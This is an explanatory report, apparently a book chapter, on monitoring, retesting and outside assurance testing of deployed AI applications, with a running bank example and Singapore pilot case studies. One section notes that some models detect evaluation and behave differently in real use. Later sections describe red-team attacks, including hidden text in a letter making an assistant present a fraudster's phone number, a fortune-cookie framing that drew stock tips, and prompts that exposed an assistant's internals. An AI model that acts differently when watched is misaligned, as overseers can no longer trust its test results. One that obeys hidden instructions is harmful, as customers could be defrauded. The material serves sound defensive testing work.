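The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen with a large "approve" button and a long form for objections would therefore be a poor design.

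*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on an AI's answer if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations can make people more trusting, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. In the illustration, a clerk who checks a drafted reply about fees should see the current fee schedule next to the draft. Asking the clerk to look up the fee before reading the draft would probably catch more errors, but it would lose most of the time the draft saves.

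Microsoft's human resources department faces this trade-off. Its advisers review and finish replies that Copilot drafts for employees, and the department handles 20% more cases as a result. The company does not report how many drafts the advisers correct, so it is unclear whether they catch the errors.

A company can measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by adding drafts with known mistakes to their queue. Suppose the bank plants 50 and its clerks catch 35, or 70%. If 2% of real drafts are wrong, the clerks will see about 20 wrong drafts in every 1,000, correct 14 and send 6. Wrong replies fall from 2% to 0.6%, but some still go out even though a human checks every reply.

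### Narrower release and withdrawal

If a team cannot fix a failure in time, it can release the product to fewer people or for fewer purposes. Microsoft first offered Copilot Health in May 2026 to selected adults in the United States, the group it had done its user research with. It released Copilot Cowork through an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

A limited release exposes fewer people to failures, but it also gives the company less evidence about rare ones. If the example bank opens its assistant to 5% of its customers, it will have about 50,000 conversations a month, and only about one will mention suicide. A month without reported problems therefore wouldn't show how the assistant handles such messages. Early users may also be unusually confident with technology, so their conversations may go better than most.

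Limiting a system's purpose can work better. The bank could launch an assistant that answers questions about fees and cards and sends everything about debt to a person. The bank would give up some of the savings it hoped for, and the assistant would still need to recognise indirect questions about debt.

Withdrawing a system is the last resort. Of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed, 12% led the company to shut the system down and 19% led to a repair. The other 69% led to no change in operation, although some companies may have made repairs without announcing them. The researchers used only public reports, so these shares may not hold for failures that companies kept private.

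Shutting a system down stops further harm, but only after the failure has already harmed some people. It also disrupts service. The bank's assistant handles a million conversations a month, and if the bank turned it off without warning, many of those customers would phone instead. Before launch, the bank should decide who can turn the assistant off and where its customers will go, and it should practise the shutdown.

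### Retesting and accepting the residual risk

The bank blocks the false phone number with a simple output rule. A program removes any phone number from the assistant's replies unless it appears in the bank's own directory. The engineers rerun the original 200 letters, and none works. A tester who did not build the fix then writes 300 new letters, and two succeed because they spell out the fraudster's number in words.

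The engineers extend the rule to cover numbers written as words, and the tester writes another 300 letters. None of them works. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate of such letters, which just meets the bank's security threshold of one success per 100 attacks. The bank adds the letters to its regression tests, which it will repeat whenever the model changes.

The retest also has to cover side effects. The bank runs 500 ordinary letters through the assistant and finds that in 15 of them the rule removed a number the customer needed, usually the debt collector's. The team decides to accept this and has the assistant tell customers to look for the number in the letter itself.

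Someone then has to accept the risk that remains. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, its rules require the team to record the residual risk and the reasons for going ahead. Microsoft also discloses some residual risks publicly. Its *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card*, which covers a later image generator, warns customers to assume that such models can produce harmful content despite filtered training data and classifiers. This is more honest than calling a product safe, but it does not tell customers how often to expect such content.

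The bank's record for this finding could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Hidden text in a letter makes the assistant present a false phone number as the bank's |
| Severity | High, because a customer could lose their savings |
| Mitigation | A program removes any phone number that is not in the bank's directory |
| Retest | No successes in 300 new letters; the true rate could be as high as 1% |
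| Side effect | Removes a number the customer needs in about 3% of ordinary letters |
| Residual risk | A fraudster could use a web address instead, which the rule does not cover |
| Decision | Launch, add a rule for web addresses within 30 days, and stop accepting pasted letters if the bank misses that date |
| Accepted by | Chief risk officer, with signature and date |

The deadline matters because an accepted risk can easily be forgotten. The chief risk officer might also reasonably refuse to sign, since the red team has already shown that the model can obey a hidden instruction, and a web address is an obvious next step for a fraudster. The bank could then launch on time without letting customers paste in letters, and add that feature once the new rule has passed its tests.

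## Monitoring and retesting after release

A release test covers one version of an application and the questions its testers expected. After release, a company also has to grade some real user conversations, look into complaints and rerun its tests whenever something changes.

### Why a passed test goes out of date

Suppose the illustrative bank's assistant passes its tests in May. In June the bank launches a student account, and the new customers ask questions that no tester thought of. In July someone uploads a mortgage brochure, and the search program starts returning it for questions about personal loans. On August 12 the cloud provider replaces the model with one that is better at most tasks but more likely to give financial advice. The bank doesn't rerun the tests because its own staff edited nothing that day.

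Microsoft warns its customers about the same kinds of change. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. It adds that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

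### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users and gives it to more only if the results are good. Microsoft tried GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, with a few of its own teams before releasing it more widely. Microsoft also offered a language model, MAI-Thinking-1, to selected customers before a public preview in August 2026.

Microsoft also ran A/B tests on its website assistant, giving two versions to different users at the same time and comparing the results. This is better than comparing one month with the next, because a holiday or a change in fees affects both groups equally.

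If the bank could choose when to adopt the new model, it could try the model on a random 5% of customers for a week. Suppose the new model raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%. The trial would cause about 120 extra failures, while a full release would cause more than 2,000 in the same week.

### What to log

To investigate a failure, the bank needs a record of the customer's message, the passages the search program found, the reply, and the versions of the model and instructions in use. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant quoted the wrong transfer fee. If the log includes the passages, an engineer can see that the assistant used an old page. Without them, the engineer would have to ask the question again, and might get the right answer because someone had since deleted the page.

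Monitoring agents requires longer records. Microsoft's Foundry can log the tools an agent called, the other agents it gave work to, and the rules the software enforced.

### Grading a sample of live conversations

Cloud providers sell services that automatically grade a sample of real conversations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) announced one with 13 built-in graders for qualities such as safety and tool use. According to AWS's *Create online evaluation*, a customer can grade from 0.01% to 100% of sessions, and the default is 10%. In one version of the software, a setting of 1.0 means 1%, so a developer who takes it to mean 100% would grade a hundredth of the intended number.

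Microsoft (2025) gives the example of grading ten conversations an hour, or 240 a day. The example bank has about 33,000 conversations a day, so it would grade about 3,300 of them under AWS's default.

The right number depends on how small a change the bank wants to detect. Suppose staff grade 200 conversations a day, which at two minutes each is nearly seven hours' work. The bank wants to know whether its failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%. The number of conversations it needs from each period, before and after the change, is approximately:

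*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The formula gives about 2,300 conversations in each period, which would take twelve days to grade at 200 a day. During those twelve days, the assistant would produce roughly 4,000 more failures than before.

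An automated grader can check more conversations, but its mistakes make the change harder to detect. The grader in the earlier example catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers. When the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the share of conversations it flags rises only from about 3.8% to 4.5%. The bank would need about 10,500 conversations in each period to detect the change. At AWS's default rate, it would have them in just over three days, so the automated grader is still faster than the staff.

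Neither method works well for rare failures. To detect a rise in wrong answers about fees from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, the bank would need about 47,000 correctly graded fee questions from each period, which is every fee question for more than three weeks. The assistant gets about 20 messages a month that mention suicide, and staff who read 200 random conversations a day would see one about every eight months. The bank should use a filter to find these messages and have someone read them all, though a filter will miss customers who express themselves indirectly.

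### User reports, alerts and rollback

Customers sometimes notice a failure before any grader does. If even one customer writes to a bank, "your assistant showed me someone else's account number," the bank should act without waiting for a statistically significant sample.

Automatic alerts need more care because too many false alarms teach staff to ignore them. Suppose the bank tracks ten scores and, every twelve days, compares each with the previous twelve days at the 5% level. Even if nothing changes, it can expect a false alarm about every 24 days. The bank could require a second sample to confirm a small change before it alerts staff.

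When an alert is real, the quickest remedy is often a rollback, or return to the previous version. OpenAI did this with an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. The bank can restore its old instructions and documents if it kept copies, but it can restore the old model only if the provider still offers it. A rollback also doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. If the second version of the assistant has changed 40 addresses wrongly, someone still has to correct them.

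### Retesting after every change

A regression test checks whether a fixed failure has returned. Cloud tools can run such tests automatically whenever a developer changes the application's code. Microsoft's tools also calculate whether the difference between two versions is statistically significant. In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, free software that helps teams turn red-team findings and past incidents into repeatable tests.

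A change to the bank's own code can trigger these tests, but the provider's new model arrives without any change to that code. The bank therefore also needs to run tests on a schedule. Microsoft supports scheduled runs of both ordinary test sets and automated attacks. Suppose the bank asks the assistant the same 500 questions every night. It usually gets about 495 right, but on August 12 it gets 470. Because the questions haven't changed, a drop this large points to a change in the application. A nightly test reveals such a change within a day, but only if the change affects questions on the list.

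The better arrangement is for the provider to announce model changes in advance and let the bank test the new model before the switch. The bank could then also replay old customer conversations through it to predict failures.

Test sets go out of date. If a test still lists a transfer fee as $15 after the fee rises to $25, it will pass the wrong answer and fail the right one. Whoever changes a fee should update the test at the same time.

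### Drift in predictive models

Banks also use models that predict a number or a category, such as whether a borrower will default. For these models, companies have long monitored drift, a change in the data a model receives or in the predictions it makes. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a variable into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now with the share in the training data:

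PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share in band *i* in the training data, *a*ᵢ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if nothing has changed. This is how it might look for the illustrative bank's loan applicants:

| Applicant's income | Training data | This quarter | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $40,000 | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
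| $40,000 to $80,000 | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Over $80,000 | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.194** |

*Monitoring data drift*, a guide from the software company Domino Data Lab, gives the generally accepted threshold as 0.2 to 0.25. The bank's index is just below that range, even though the share of high earners has fallen from half to less than a third.

Small samples can also make drift appear by chance. With ten equal bands and only 100 new applicants, the index would average roughly 0.1 even if the population had not changed.

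A model can have a high population stability index (PSI) for income and still be accurate. If it predicts correctly for both low and high earners, a change in the mix of incomes does little harm. Predictions that get worse while the PSI stays at zero are more dangerous. This happens if interest rates rise and people on the same incomes start to default more often.

The three cloud providers measure drift in different ways:

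- **Microsoft:** Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* offers five measures for input data, including PSI, and lets customers set the alert thresholds. The software also counts missing values, values of the wrong type and values outside the range in the reference data. These checks would catch a form that started recording income in thousands of dollars.
- **Amazon:** AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends free software that calculates PSI and a second statistic for every input. AWS closed its older monitoring service to new customers on July 30, 2026.
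- **Google:** Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists two measures. L-infinity is the largest change in any one category's share, and Jensen–Shannon divergence compares whole distributions. In Google Cloud's *Monitor features*, the default alert threshold is 0.3.

The default thresholds are worth checking before anyone relies on them. If the bank stored income as the three categories in the table, the L-infinity distance would be 0.20, too low to trigger Google's default alert. One of AWS's programs alerts when more than 30% of inputs drift, while a simpler one sets the limit at 5%. For a model with 20 inputs, the first would alert after seven had drifted and the second after two.

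Another default AWS setting sends an alert when a model's accuracy falls below 80%. Most borrowers repay their loans, so a useless model that predicted that everyone would repay might never trigger the alert.

Measuring accuracy requires actual outcomes, which may take a year or more to arrive for a loan. AWS's software matches late outcomes to the original predictions. It can also compare selection rates and error rates between groups such as age bands.

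A chatbot's input is text, so there are no income bands to compare. The bank could instead sort customers' questions by topic and calculate a PSI for the topics. A jump in June would have shown the bank that students were asking about topics its test set did not cover.

### When something goes wrong

On August 14, two days after the model change, a customer of the illustrative bank complains that the assistant told her to pay off her loan early. She did, and paid a $400 charge. Following its written plan for such incidents, the bank sends all questions about loans to staff and preserves the logs. A search finds 900 conversations about early repayment since the change. Staff read them in about 30 hours and find 140 in which the assistant gave advice. The bank writes to those customers, refunds the charges and adds some of the conversations to its regression tests.

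Without the logs, the bank could have helped only the customer who complained. Microsoft has similar written plans, which it calls playbooks, for 13 topics and practises them in drills.

Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025. The most common topics were malicious use, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and command injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run commands. Microsoft also saw notable growth in attacks that use hidden instructions to target programming agents.

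Of the cases, 28% were not vulnerabilities, 21.3% involved information disclosure, and 13% involved harm that came from the AI itself. If these percentages refer to the roughly 600 submissions that became full AI safety or security cases, staff had escalated about 170 that were not vulnerabilities. Microsoft calls the data "inherently noisy" and says to treat the percentages as directional.

The number of submissions, like a count of red-team findings, is not a failure rate. The breakdown also does not separate faults outsiders reported from those Microsoft's monitoring found, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitoring works.

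### The Copilot audit-log fault

In 2025 Microsoft had to deal with a fault in the Microsoft 365 audit log, which records who opened which file. Companies rely on this log to investigate leaks and comply with privacy laws. When Copilot reads a file for an employee, the log should show it.

On July 4, 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Microsoft's Copilot sometimes read files without recording the access in the audit log. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* names him as Zack Korman, and he describes the discovery in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Korman came across the gap by chance while testing a product that depended on the log. He then found that users could cause it deliberately, so a dishonest employee could read files without being logged. Another researcher had reported the problem a year earlier.

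Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman a full fix would arrive on August 17. It declined to give the flaw a public identification number because customers did not have to install anything. On August 14, it told him it had no plans to inform customers about the flaw.

Microsoft described the case in its 2026 transparency report. A separate internal logging system had recorded the activity, so investigators could search more than 90 million security logs. They found no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed exploitation.

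The search is reassuring about deliberate attacks. But Korman found the gap by accident, so ordinary use had probably left entries missing from many companies' logs. A hospital that has to prove who opened a patient's file would want to know about missing entries even if nobody had attacked it. Microsoft says it restored normal logging but doesn't say whether it filled in those entries.

Customers could not have run the same search because Microsoft held the second set of logs, but they can test the log they have. Once a month, someone at the bank could ask an assistant to open ten known files and check that ten entries appear in the log.

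### What monitoring misses

Privacy limits which user conversations a company may read. Customers tell a bank's AI assistant about debts, illnesses and divorces, and may not expect an employee to read what they wrote. For research on how people use Copilot, Microsoft removed identifying details from 37.5 million conversations and used programs to classify them, so that no researcher read the text. This method can show which topics are common, but it is less useful for finding failures, because nobody can read a doubtful conversation to check how the program classified it.

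Deployers often have only a partial view of how AI is used. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately keeps the text of prompts and replies out of the audit log, so customers who want the text have to use a separate tool designed for legal investigations. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that they could not see what suppliers' applications did with their data. Some did not know which AI tools their employees were using on personal accounts.

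User reports also miss some problems. Rao and colleagues note that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or if they do not know they can. Others never learn that anything went wrong. If the bank's assistant quotes a $25 fee as $15, the customer will probably notice the difference on the bill. If it quotes the fee as $45, some customers will give up on the transfer and never find out. Based on its complaints, the bank could then conclude that the assistant mostly quotes fees that are too low.

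Monitoring costs money, and one workshop participant said suppliers have no reason to build it until customers want it. Another said many organisations do not check whether people use their models for forbidden purposes, such as making images of child sexual abuse. The NIST study is qualitative, so it does not estimate what share of deployers monitor their systems.

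## What outside firms do when hired to test a system

An outside firm tests a client's application and reports how it fails. Before testing starts, the firm and the client have to agree on a contract, what the testers may see, and which risks they will look for. Clients usually keep the results private, so little is published about the failures testers find, although their methods are well covered.

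### Testing and advice

Firms use "AI assurance" to describe different services. In technical testing, a firm sends inputs to the application and evaluates the outputs. In advisory work, it reads the client's policies, interviews staff and suggests changes, such as who should approve a release. Resaro, a specialist firm, sells both, and its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists technical evaluation and stress tests separately from advice and training.

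The illustrative bank needs to know whether it is hiring an adviser or a tester. An adviser could write an excellent document management policy without noticing that the assistant quotes a $15 fee for a transfer that costs $25. A tester would probably catch the wrong fee but might never learn that nobody at the bank is responsible for deleting old fee schedules.

The large accounting firms want to sell both kinds of work. In June 2025, Kissin (2025), in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to launch AI assurance services. PwC's UK firm was already checking whether clients' chatbots answered accurately and showed bias. Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, lists what KPMG announced that September:

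- risk assessments, reviews of controls and hands-on tests of AI systems
- checks of a model's accuracy, assumptions and compliance with regulations
- reviews of whether new AI systems affect the controls on a company's financial reporting
- formal assurance against published standards

A firm can review controls without asking an assistant any questions, so a buyer should find out how much of the fee pays for hands-on tests.

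EY was more cautious. Its UK technology risk leader, Pragasen Morgan, told Kissin that none of the four firms was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. He pointed out that a model may respond differently to the same situation over time, and that an auditor could face large liabilities if a product it had vouched for went wrong. Neither Kissin nor Bramwell reports how many systems these firms tested, how often the systems failed, or whether any client dropped a product as a result.

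### From contract to report

In the illustration, the bank hires a firm to test its assistant for four weeks. The bank and the firm first negotiate who is liable if something goes wrong, who may keep the test data and whether the bank may show the report to its regulator. These talks can be slow. When PwC tested a tool for Standard Chartered, the two organisations needed "a considerable amount of time" for risk reviews and contracts before they could start, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025).

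The bank next decides how much access to give the testers. At a minimum, they could type questions into the bank's website like any customer. An API, a connection between programs, would let their software send thousands of messages to a private copy of the assistant. If they can also see the assistant's instructions and the passages its search program finds, they can often explain a failure as well as report it.

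Banks have good reasons to limit testers' access, but the limits can be severe. PwC also tested a chatbot that staff at UOB, a Singapore bank, use to analyse companies' public reports. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), PwC could not use the staff's exact prompts or the answers that the bank's experts had already checked. It tested similar questions on ten public documents in a separate copy of the system, and someone had to enter each question by hand. PwC spent about 520 hours on the project and UOB about 80. Both describe the results as only a proxy for how the real tool performs.

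The client and the firm then choose which risks to test. Fourtitude, a software supplier for the Malaysian market, worried that its customer-service chatbot would offend racial, cultural or religious sensitivities, get facts wrong, or be hard to use. The testing firm AIDX examined only the first risk.

Building the test data often takes longer than running the tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) gives the timetable for AIDX's work, which took about three weeks:

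| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Discuss the project and connect the systems | 3 |
| Run the tests | 1 |
| Analyse and discuss the first results | 1 |
| Design and run extra tests | 3 |
| Write and review the report | 3 |

Fourtitude supplied 68 prompts on sensitive topics because AIDX had trouble finding culturally relevant material for Malaysia. AIDX then applied ten attack methods to each prompt, which made 680 more tests. These provide less evidence than 680 unrelated tests would, because each set of ten is based on the same prompt. Human experts reviewed only the replies that scored worst, so they could have missed a harmful reply that the automated grader scored well.

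The firm and its client usually need to discuss the first results. Suppose the firm sends 600 messages about debt to the example bank's assistant and flags 24 replies as forbidden financial advice. The bank agrees that 18 of them break its rule, a failure rate of 3%. The other six are statements like "many people in your position choose to repay early", and the rule doesn't make clear whether these count as advice. The bank rewrites the rule, and the firm lists the six replies separately in its report so that the bank can't have them left out just by disputing them.

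After the bank changes the assistant's instructions, the firm sends 600 new messages and finds two failures. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, but the fix has clearly helped. The messages must be new because the bank's engineers have seen the old ones. The bank should also include the retest in the original contract, or it may have no budget left when the fix is ready to test.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

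The most detailed public account of such work comes from Singapore. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May they had paired 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States.

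The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot in which outside testers assessed 17 applications. Each application had to be in use or about to go into use, which excluded experiments. The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and they had to test all of it, not just the model. Sixteen applications were already in use, seven of them in trial versions or with a limited group of users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served the public. The foundation calls all 17 participants deployers, though five were software makers that intended their clients to deploy the product.

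Inaccuracy was the most common concern, raised in 15 of the 17 cases. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks (public sets of standard test questions) except to look for general problems such as harmful content. Such benchmarks can't show whether a bank's assistant knows the bank's fees. Nine projects used test data specific to the application, ten simulated unusual situations, and seven included red teaming.

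Thirteen of the 17 had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Resaro, for example, tested an assistant from Tookitaki, which makes software for investigating suspected money laundering. The assistant summarizes each suspicious case for an investigator. Resaro had no real customer records, so it created artificial ones and checked the summaries against them. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) says the 400 test summaries included 100 in Mandarin and 100 based on deliberately corrupted records, some with errors such as negative ages. Resaro also sent the assistant's chatbot 300 questions, including attempts to get data that an investigator should not see.

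Firms most often used human reviewers and language models to evaluate the results. One was used in 13 projects and the other in 14, but the foundation's text and table disagree about which. Nine or ten projects used fixed rules, and four used smaller models. Most of the firms that relied on a language model also had people check its assessments. Experts were in short supply, and the foundation found that organisations underestimated how much of the experts' time testing would take.

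Participants also learned more when they tested the steps inside an application. At Changi General Hospital, an assistant reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends when a patient should have the next check-up. Besides judging the final recommendation, the testing firm, Softserve, compared the extracted facts with a doctor's version, then worked out what the medical guideline would recommend based on those facts. The first check catches errors such as a missed polyp, and the second catches a wrong interval recommended from correct facts. The guideline works like a flow chart, so a short program could do the checking without using another language model as a judge.

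Testers typically used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took two to four weeks and 50 to 100 hours of combined work by the testers and their clients. A system that passed every test in a set of that size could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

The firms can get this arithmetic wrong. In an essay in the pilot report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. But 10,000 independent prompts would have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

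The foundation didn't ask to see any test results, so its report is good evidence of how testing firms work and what they find difficult, but not of how many failures they found or missed.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on July 7, 2025, according to the OECD database entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Projects last up to three months. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the two parties keep the test results confidential but must publish a case study, in a set format, that omits them. A participant can also keep regulators out of the project. The programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17.

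### PwC and Standard Chartered's email drafts

Standard Chartered's relationship managers for wealthy customers use a tool that drafts personalized emails about investments. The tool combines a customer's portfolio and preferences with the bank's view of the markets, and the manager reviews the draft before sending it. A made-up figure or a promise about returns could mislead a customer and break the bank's rules.

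Standard Chartered first gave PwC 20 invented customer profiles with two drafts for each. The two organisations then created more, including unusual cases. The bank ran the tool itself and passed the drafts to PwC, along with the tool's instructions.

PwC turned those instructions into a checklist. If they banned promissory language, for example, a language model would check every draft for it. PwC also compared each draft with the customer's data to find invented or contradictory statements, and measured how much the drafts varied when the tool received the same data twice. Experts independently graded some of the drafts to check the automated grader.

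A checklist drawn from the tool's own instructions can show whether the tool follows them, but not whether an instruction is missing. If nobody had told the tool to mention an investment's fees, a draft without them would have passed. Experts reading the drafts might notice the omission, but PwC said its access to experts was limited. PwC also found that realistic customer profiles were slow to write.

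PwC spent about 520 hours on the work and the bank about 100, while the language models cost only a few hundred dollars. The findings are confidential. PwC and the bank mention "strengths and ambiguities" in the tool and say the results will guide its development, but they don't publish the failure rates, the final number of drafts or any changes they made.

### Two firms test Changi Airport's chatbot

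AskMax answers travellers' questions about Singapore's Changi Airport, such as where to check in or how to get into the city. Two firms tested it in the pilot. PRISM Eval, from Paris, tried to make it produce harmful content, and Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated ordinary conversations.

PRISM Eval's software sent AskMax about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate, violence and illegal activities, and adapted its attacks to the replies. A language model scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and PRISM Eval counted scores of 3 or more as successful attacks. Its main measure was the average number of steps needed to get a harmful reply. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), there is no agreed number of steps that a public chatbot should withstand to count as robust enough, so the airport judged the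 results against its own expectations.

Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic in the chatbot's document collection. It checked for invented facts, offensive language and refusals to answer reasonable questions. Needless refusals matter at an airport because they leave travellers without help. The firm adjusted its automated graders three or four times to match what the airport wanted, and people then checked a sample of the graders' verdicts from every topic.

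The case study calls 100 conversations per topic "statistically robust". That is enough to reveal a common problem, but a topic with no failures in the test could still have a true failure rate of 3%. The firm also changed its priorities halfway through, after it noticed patterns in the first results. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but it makes the overall rates harder to interpret.

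The plan was to measure a baseline, make improvements and test again. The published account shows that the airport had its chatbot tested thoroughly, but it gives no failure rates from either firm and doesn't describe any improvement or the results of a second round. Readers therefore can't tell whether the chatbot did well.

### A Thai bank's staff assistant

The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, from the later sandbox, discloses more about what went wrong. KBTG, the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank, has an assistant that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits. It is supposed to give facts, not recommendations. KBTG hired Vulcan, a security firm, to test it in the ways employees write: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai spelled with the Latin alphabet.

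Vulcan combined 11 threats with 29 attack techniques and four ways of writing, for 1,276 test cases. It repeated attacks in separate sessions, since some worked only occasionally. Thai speakers wrote the prompts in the Latin alphabet. Vulcan found several failures:

- **Investment advice:** When Vulcan asked in Thai for a fortune-cookie message that included the best stocks to buy, the assistant named specific shares.
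- **Internal details:** Asked in Latin-alphabet Thai how it worked, the assistant began to describe its own search process, which could help an attacker.
- **Bias:** It gave discriminatory replies about people from rural Thailand, compared with people from Bangkok.

The assistant did better on subjects that are well known to be sensitive, such as Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy and its border dispute with Cambodia.

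Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English. There were only 319 test cases for each way of writing, and Vulcan acknowledged that the sample was limited, so the difference may be chance. Attacks in Latin-alphabet Thai had the lowest success rate of the four, but Vulcan concluded that the assistant had failed to understand many of them. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the assistant was safer when attacked this way.

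The account is much more useful than the other two because it includes real examples, but it omits the success rates and what KBTG changed. It recommends stronger controls and closer monitoring, both of which Vulcan sells.

One participant in the original pilot did describe changes. Unique, which makes an assistant for investment research, says in its *AI Verify Foundation* that tests by the firm QuantPi showed where poor search results led to poor answers and helped it "tweak search and prompts".

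Here is how the six projects compare:

| Application and tester | Tests | Client's time | Tester's time | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered's email drafts, PwC | 20 customer profiles at first, then more | 100 hours | 520 hours | None |
| UOB's staff chatbot, PwC | Questions about 10 documents | 80 hours | 520 hours | None |
| Changi Airport's chatbot, PRISM Eval | About 27,000 prompts | 50 hours, plus a week for the developer | 50 hours | None |
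| Tookitaki's investigation assistant, Resaro | 400 summaries, 300 questions | 30 hours | 120 hours | None |
| Fourtitude's customer-service chatbot, AIDX | 68 supplied prompts, 680 attacks | Not stated | About 11 working days | A disguised chart |
| KBTG's staff assistant, Vulcan | 1,276 attacks | Two people, about 4 weeks | One or two people, about 2 weeks | Examples, but no rates |

A firm that runs more tests does not necessarily do more work. PRISM Eval ran by far the most tests in the fewest hours because its software wrote and graded them, while PwC had to build a checklist for a single bank.

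### What outsiders add

Outsiders bring skills that a client may lack. KBTG's Thai-speaking staff could have written prompts in the Latin alphabet, but probably could not have matched Vulcan's collection of 29 attack techniques. A good software tester can get a model to describe how to grow a pathogen, but judging whether the description would work takes a biologist. Even Microsoft, which has its own red team, works with universities and government institutes to study risks and improve its testing. It has also begun research with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on detecting attacks that compromise an agent's work.

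A list of partners doesn't tell a customer which products they tested, how long they had or what they were allowed to see.

A firm that tests many systems can also notice things that no single client would. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same language model could pass tests for invented facts in one system and fail them in another, depending on its instructions and the subject. AIDX ran its attacks on both Fourtitude's chatbot and the model underneath it, and the chatbot did better. This suggests the added safeguards were working, but the published chart is disguised, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

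### What limits them

Outside testers are often less independent of the client's point of view than they seem. Fourtitude wrote the prompts on which AIDX based its attacks, and Standard Chartered supplied the instructions that became PwC's checklist. Both clients knew their subject better than the testers did, so their input made the tests more relevant, but it also meant that the testers mainly examined what the client had directed them to.

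The client can also leave out a risk. UOB's chatbot was not tested for bias, partly on the grounds that employees review its answers before using them. That is a weak reason because people often fail to correct a machine's mistakes. In the illustration, a tester might notice on the first day that an abusive partner could read a customer's saved conversations, but be unable to investigate under the contract. The bank could address this by reserving a fifth of the testers' hours for risks they think it has missed.

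Access and time limit what even a well-chosen team can find. Five of the pilot's 17 projects had trouble with confidentiality, privacy or security, five with slow or restricted connections, and four with missing records of what happened inside the application. A project lasting a few weeks also covers only the version of the system that exists at the time. PwC could test only the features of Standard Chartered's tool that were already working.

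It is also unclear how much a test's result depends on which firm runs it. Participants in the pilot wanted standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same outcome, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. The pilot did not test whether two firms would agree, because the two at Changi Airport were mostly looking for different things.

A client with enough money could try it. Suppose the example bank hires two firms, gives them the same access and the same four weeks, and keeps them from talking to each other. The first finds 20 different faults and the second finds 15, with five on both lists. Biologists who count fish in a lake use the overlap between two catches to estimate the total:

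estimated total = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Together the firms have found 30 faults, so about 30 more may remain. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the firms search independently. In practice both firms will tend to find the obvious faults, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The bank should therefore treat the estimate of 30 remaining faults as closer to a minimum.

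## Audits, certificates and the independence of auditors

Customers, insurers and regulators may rely on an auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence. How much they can infer from that conclusion depends on what the auditor examined, how thoroughly, and who chose and paid the auditor.

### What an auditor's conclusion can mean

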